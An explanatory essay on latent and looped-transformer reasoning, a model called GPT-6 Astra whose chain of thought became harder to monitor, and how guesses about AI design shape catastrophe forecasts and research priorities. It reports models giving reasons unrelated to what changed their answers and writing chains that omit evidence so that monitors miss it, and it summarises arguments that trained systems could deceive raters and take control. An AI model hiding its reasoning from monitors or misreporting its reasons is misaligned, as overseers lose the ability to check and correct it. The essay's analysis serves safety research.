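Generating text costs money because the model runs all its layers for every token. Suppose a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, which takes 100,000 layer computations. If its developer runs 50 of the layers twice, and the model then needs only 400 tokens, the total falls to 60,000. The developer uses 40 per cent less computation, and anyone checking the reasoning has 60 per cent less text to read.

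Theory also favours depth over written steps for some problems. Checking whether two stations on a railway map are connected by writing down one link at a time might take 1,000 steps. A neural network that doubles the distance it covers in each round can cover 1,024 links in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve this kind of problem if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and finds that adding depth is more efficient than adding written steps.

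Kahn cites studies in which models that reuse layers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. Another commercial motive he mentions is that rivals find it harder to copy a model by training on its outputs if part of its reasoning never appears as text.

### Coconut and later methods

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method developed mainly at Meta. An ordinary model turns the last layer's vector into a token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the vector straight back in. Training starts with written solutions and replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one path.

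A 2025 method called CODI trains a model to reason in vectors and to match some of the internal states of a model that reasons in writing. The table compares both methods with written reasoning on the same models.

| Method and model | Test | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Logic puzzles that need search | 97.0% | 77.5% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | School mathematics | 34.1% | 42.9% |
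| CODI, GPT-2 | School mathematics | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI, Llama (1 billion weights) | School mathematics | 55.6% | 61.6% |

The only tasks on which latent reasoning clearly outperformed written reasoning were puzzles where it helps to search many paths. Published research on latent reasoning still uses small models. The largest model tested in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had 4 billion weights.

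Looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing each token, have done better. They add latent reasoning without giving up text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, and its score on easy science questions rose from about 35 to 70 per cent as the number of passes increased from 1 to 32. Ouro, a looped model from 2025 with 2.6 billion weights, scored 55.7 on a hard test of academic knowledge, compared with 53.7 for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The models had different training data, so looping may not explain the whole result.

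### What favours text

Latent loops, like the old recurrent networks, are slow to train because each step needs the result of the one before. *AI 2027* notes that this matters most in pre-training. In reinforcement learning the model already generates its attempts one token at a time, so the penalty should shrink as developers spend more of their budget on reinforcement learning.

Developers also have plenty of human reasoning in words to train models on, but none in vectors. They can correct a bad step in a written solution, or read an agent's log to find where it went wrong. These advantages save engineers time, which gives even a company that doesn't care about safety a reason to keep using text.

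Customer demand is probably weaker. Since 2024, OpenAI has generally shown customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the full text, and they have kept buying. Regulators may care more. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says being able to observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes. But rules that call for human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, don't necessarily require a readable chain of thought.

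### The *AI 2027* prediction

In the scenario, a fictional laboratory gives its agents latent reasoning in March 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it "neuralese" because people can't read it. They guessed that real laboratories hadn't adopted it by 2025 because the gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency, and they forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027. They also said that models might instead learn an efficient artificial language, or keep reasoning in mostly honest English.

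Other forecasters were divided. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expects language models to keep using written reasoning. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median forecast of June 2027 that August, with a 25% chance of release before 18 September 2026. Only 13 forecasters had contributed.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two weeks before that date. Kahn, following a report in The Information, writes that part of Astra is a looped transformer. Astra still writes a chain of thought, because the looping happens before each token and doesn't stop the model from writing that token. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore wrong for Astra.

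*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as replying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If it was 120 layers, Astra's would be at most 240, and a calculation of 1,000 steps would have to pass through text at least four times instead of eight. Alexander points out that OpenAI could have reached the same depth by adding layers, and that nobody would have called that neuralese.

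Depth may be a poor measure of how much a model can do between tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports an outside test in which models had to answer without written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra completed tasks about 4 times as long as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, and 7 times as long as GPT-4 did. Better training could account for some of this gain, since a model can learn to do more with each layer.

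As of October 2026, the prediction hasn't come true. No leading company is known to have replaced the written chain of thought with open-ended latent reasoning, though Astra is a step in that direction and the forecast period has six months left.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability "has decreased". In the main tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, tried to answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

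Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence. Some chains were empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of mathematics task it can do this way has grown about tenfold, although the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If the result is right, the range of tasks that Astra can do only by writing out its reasoning has shrunk considerably.

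Researchers disagree about what caused the drop. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper, attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to Astra's architecture or to training that rewarded particular kinds of reasoning text. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *Astra is hard to monitor*, because the decline is larger than he would expect from the trend in earlier models. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain one related change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, and is still investigating what does.

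If Korbak is right, a ban on looped transformers would do little to preserve readable reasoning, because any sufficiently capable model will need to write less. If the looped architecture helped make Astra's reasoning less readable, developers could recover some readability by giving up some efficiency. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a version of Astra trained without loops.

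### Readable text that gives the wrong reasons

Latent reasoning hides a model's steps, but even a readable chain of thought can give the wrong reasons for the model's answer. In one group of OpenAI's tests, on health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to the change. Monitors did worse on these questions with Astra than with Sol even when the chains were the same length, so longer reasoning didn't solve the problem.

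This fault predates Astra. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time.

Researchers can detect such misreporting by running a question with and without the hint. If 40 answers in 100 change and only 10 of the explanations mention the hint, at least 30 explanations have left out something that affected the answer. But this method works only for influences that researchers think to test. A rule that kept all reasoning in text would prevent the first problem but not misreporting.

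### Whether commitments have held against cost

OpenAI has kept some safeguards despite their drawbacks. It says it limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. It monitors all of Astra's tool use, which it says takes significant computing power, and has no plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning.

But OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI justified this by pointing to tests in which Astra respected safety limits more often than Sol. Mowshowitz objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour depends on reading its chain of thought. The company says it won't accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but it hasn't said where the limit is. So far the commitment has affected how OpenAI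 pursues efficiency but hasn't stopped a launch.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra's design was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's reply suggests the charge is too strong for Astra itself. The more serious worry is that rivals will copy the technique and take it further. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays other outlets' reporting, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

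A company that gives up a 40 per cent saving may lose customers to one that doesn't, so Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on a technical standard for the whole industry. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord have agreed to hire outside auditors and announce controls for monitoring their models' alignment by 31 December 2026. None of the commitments listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* requires the companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

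## How these estimates change forecasts and research priorities

Forecasters often use an estimate of which AI systems developers will build as one input when they calculate the chance of a catastrophe or the date when machines take over research. Safety researchers also use such estimates to decide what to work on, because a method that suits one kind of system may be useless for another.

### One factor in Carlsmith's calculation

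In his 2021 report, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six claims to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI systems would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable systems that plan and understand what power would bring them | 0.65 |
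| They have strong incentives to build such systems | 0.80 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed versions that still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

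or about 5 per cent.

The 0.80 is Carlsmith's estimate of the selection pressure towards planners. He left 0.20 mainly for the possibility that groups of specialised systems, or networks that don't really plan, would do most of the work. A reader who finds Drexler's account of AI services more convincing might halve the 0.80, which would halve the result to 2.6 per cent. A reader who is certain that the incentives are strong would raise the 0.80 to 1, but the result would rise to only 6.4 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, so he must have changed his mind about more than the incentives.

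Halving the product doesn't quite halve the total risk, because Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six claims. For example, someone might build a dangerous planner out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. If these cases add 1.5 points, halving the incentives factor reduces the total from 6.6 to 4.1 per cent, a fall of 39 per cent.

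The factors also depend on one another. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives the third claim a probability of 0.35 when he doesn't assume strong incentives. If *x* is its probability when the incentives are weak, then

$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2x = 0.35,$$

so *x* is 0.15. He explains that without strong incentives, a flawed system is less likely to look attractive.

Multiplying the six numbers is still correct because each is conditional on the claims before it, but a reader who changes one may have to change others. Suppose she doubts the incentives because specialised systems do most jobs well. Even if the incentives are strong enough to count, they will probably be weaker than Carlsmith supposed, and companies will take fewer risks to use planners. If that leads her to lower the fourth factor from 0.65 to 0.5 as well, the result falls to 2 per cent.

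Dependence can also make the original estimate too low. Carlsmith warns that people may give the later claims too little probability because they find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier ones are true. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks the six-step format may bias people towards low estimates. He would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that required three independent successes, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of reaching it would be 51 per cent.

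Carlsmith got results from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for all the factors. Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the same chain for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3 per cent, though he later thought 4 was closer. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic that people could fix the problems. Their disagreement about which designs would prevail mattered less.

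### Timelines that follow one line of systems

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often include a guess about its design, even when they don't give a probability for it. Many extrapolate the "time horizon" that METR measures, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses time horizons to forecast when AI companies will have an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because they thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as they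 had assumed before.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is

$$d\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}.$$

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, this removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months. The formula assumes that the methods that raised models' horizons from minutes to hours will also raise them from weeks to years.

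Later in 2026, AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. It added two other forecasting methods, one that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and one that extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. His forecast depends heavily on the starting value.

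| Uplift today | Basis | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downwards | 8.9 | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's own staff | 2.7 | 13 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three track the same companies' language models. If those models can't learn something that programming requires, their time horizons, uplift and revenue could all fall short of the forecast. The agreement therefore gives some protection against a bad measurement, but very little against a wrong guess about how AI systems will be designed.

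Steven Byrnes starts from a different design, an undiscovered learning algorithm like the one he thinks the human cortex runs. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives his guess that superintelligence will take "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. With no trend to extend, he points out that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in five years, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. But he doubts, from what he has seen of current research, that anyone will succeed in under five years.

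An automated coder is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so both forecasts could be right. Good results from language models therefore have only a limited effect on Byrnes's forecast. In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes said that what the models could do would probably have surprised him if he had had to guess beforehand. He no longer says they will "plateau", since they may keep improving at many things. He still expects them to struggle with work far from anything in their training data.

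The two forecasts also differ in how much warning people would get. If the trend forecasts are right, people can tell from each new model roughly how close the milestone is. Byrnes thinks a new design could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that weaker versions would come first and that developers would probably combine them with language models, so the change would be more gradual.

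If language models fall short, advanced AI is less likely to arrive soon, but it still could. In another reply to Byrnes, a commenter notes that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000, and may cost $30,000 in five years. The commenter thinks such reasons alone justify at most about a 25 per cent chance of advanced AI within ten years. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander makes a rougher guess that the next advance comparable to the transformer is about nine years away, because the transformer is nine years old and, as a rule of thumb, things last about as long again as they already have.

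A forecaster can include both possibilities. Suppose she gives a 0.7 chance that present methods can reach some milestone, with an 80 per cent chance of success by 2035 if they can. If they can't, she gives a new design a 25 per cent chance by then. Her overall forecast is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.635.$$

If the forecaster lowers her probability that no new design is needed from 70 to 40 per cent, her forecast of reaching the milestone by 2035 falls to 47 per cent. If 2035 arrives without the milestone, then under her original estimates the chance that a new design is needed rises from 30 to about 62 per cent.

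### What safety researchers prepare for

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for preparing for "prosaic" AI, meaning systems as capable as people that developers build by extending known methods such as deep learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought this was worthwhile even if prosaic AI wasn't the most likely outcome, because it could come soon and researchers could already test their ideas on existing systems. If they failed to make prosaic AI safe, they would at least have a concrete problem to show developers.

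So far this has been a good bet. The leading systems of 2026 descend from the techniques of 2016 and 2017, and developers use methods Christiano helped to create, such as training models on human judgements of their answers. If Byrnes is right about the next design, much of the work on language models will be of little use for it. Some could still apply, because people would also have to decide what to reward in a brain-like system.

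Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a narrower assumption in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She supposed that a company would train one large network on many tasks, largely through reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and that companies would be racing and would take only basic precautions. She argued that such a system would learn to get high ratings by any means that worked, including deceiving the raters, and might eventually take control from them. Her argument gives researchers reason to improve the ratings, test for deception and study what happens inside the network.

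Developers now do much of what Cotra described, but automatic tests often replace the human raters. Research that only makes people better raters is less useful when a program scores the work. Her broader concern still applies, because a model can exploit a badly written test just as it can exploit a careless rater.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents could be a safer design. These programs store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text and call on a language model to reason about them. People can give such an agent a goal in words, without inventing a numerical reward, and can read its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore want more research on language agents and less on agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

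Companies have since combined the two by training the language models inside their agents with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The stored text is still useful, but the model may have learned habits that don't appear in it. Chain-of-thought monitoring and tools for reading an agent's plans would lose most of their value if developers moved to latent reasoning.

Byrnes studies how the brain's reward system makes people care about others, hoping to give a future AI similar motives. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety are working as though language models will lead smoothly to superintelligence. If that happens, his research may be largely unnecessary, though he says he is glad that others are preparing for that possibility.

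AI companies can also lose money by guessing wrong about how models will learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that laboratories pay suppliers for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training will have been pointless if models soon learn such skills on the job.

### Choosing between two programmes

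Suppose a funder can support only one of two research programmes. One is tied to a particular design and is worth 100 if that design arrives and 10 if it doesn't. The other, perhaps work on computer security or on legal liability for AI accidents, is worth 60 either way. If the design has a probability *p*, the tied programme is better when

$$100p + 10(1-p) > 60, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

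A programme that depends on several properties at once will rarely pass this test. In the earlier invented forecast, the probability of a single-model transformer agent was only 0.21, assuming its properties were independent. The probability of an agent of any kind was 0.7, so a programme that depends only on the system being an agent passes easily.

The funder can also look for work that would still be useful if the guess were wrong. For example, researchers in the tied programme might test their methods on two architectures. If this raised the programme's value under a wrong guess from 10 to 40, it would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one third. Scientist AI is harder to fit into the calculation because its developers hope to make their design more likely to be built, as well as prepare for it.

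A research field can divide its effort among several designs. Suppose language models have a 0.7 chance of leading to superintelligence and brain-like designs have a 0.3 chance, and that 95 of 100 researchers work on language models and the other 5 on brain-like designs. If the value of work on a design grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, one more researcher adds value in proportion to the design's probability divided by the number already working on it. This is 0.7/95, or about 0.007, for language models and 0.3/5, or 0.06, for brain-like designs, so an additional researcher would add about eight times as much value by working on brain-like designs.

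This result assumes that researchers on both designs are equally productive, but nobody can run experiments on brain-like AI before it exists. If this makes each researcher working on it a tenth as productive, the advantage disappears. Funders therefore have to estimate both how likely a design is and how much researchers can learn about it before it arrives.

### Forecasts that change what gets built

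Forecasts can affect their own accuracy by changing where money and people go. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He later revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what suppliers would have to deliver to keep up, and companies expected to fall behind if they missed the targets. Moore came to regard his prediction as largely self-fulfilling.

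A pessimistic forecast reduced funding for machine translation. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, saw no immediate prospect of useful automatic translation. It recommended research on language and on aids for human translators, which favoured augmentation over automation. American funding for automatic translation then largely stopped for more than a decade. More money might not have changed the result much, because the computers of the time were so limited.

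Warnings about AI may also have helped create AI companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, and both companies might have existed anyway.

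Individual forecasters have also moved into the industry. Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years in 2021, and OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published a forecast of rapid progress called *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. Neither case shows that a forecast changed which design developers built, since Kokotajlo worked on policy and a fund that buys existing shares gives companies little new money.

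Byrnes worries that public warnings about language models help win support for researchers who are trying to replace those models. He says these researchers already describe their work as more "controllable" or "robust". If he is right that their designs would be more dangerous, the warnings could increase the risk. He gives examples of the language these researchers use, but doesn't show that any of them received funding because of it.

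A simple model shows how feedback can make a forecaster look better than she is. Suppose a design has a chance *m* of prevailing on its merits. Investors follow a published forecast *f*, and their money has a weight *w* in the outcome. The actual chance is

$$p = (1-w)m + wf.$$

If *m* is 0.4, *f* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.5, the actual chance is 0.55. The forecaster overrates the design by 30 percentage points, but her forecast is only 15 points above the actual chance. If *w* is 1, any forecast she publishes will be exactly right.

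Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their assumptions about how people will respond. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, without trying to predict whether governments will slow it down. Someone forecasting which AI designs will prevail could similarly publish two probabilities for agents, one assuming research funding stays as it is now and the other assuming funders move a given share of it to tool AI.
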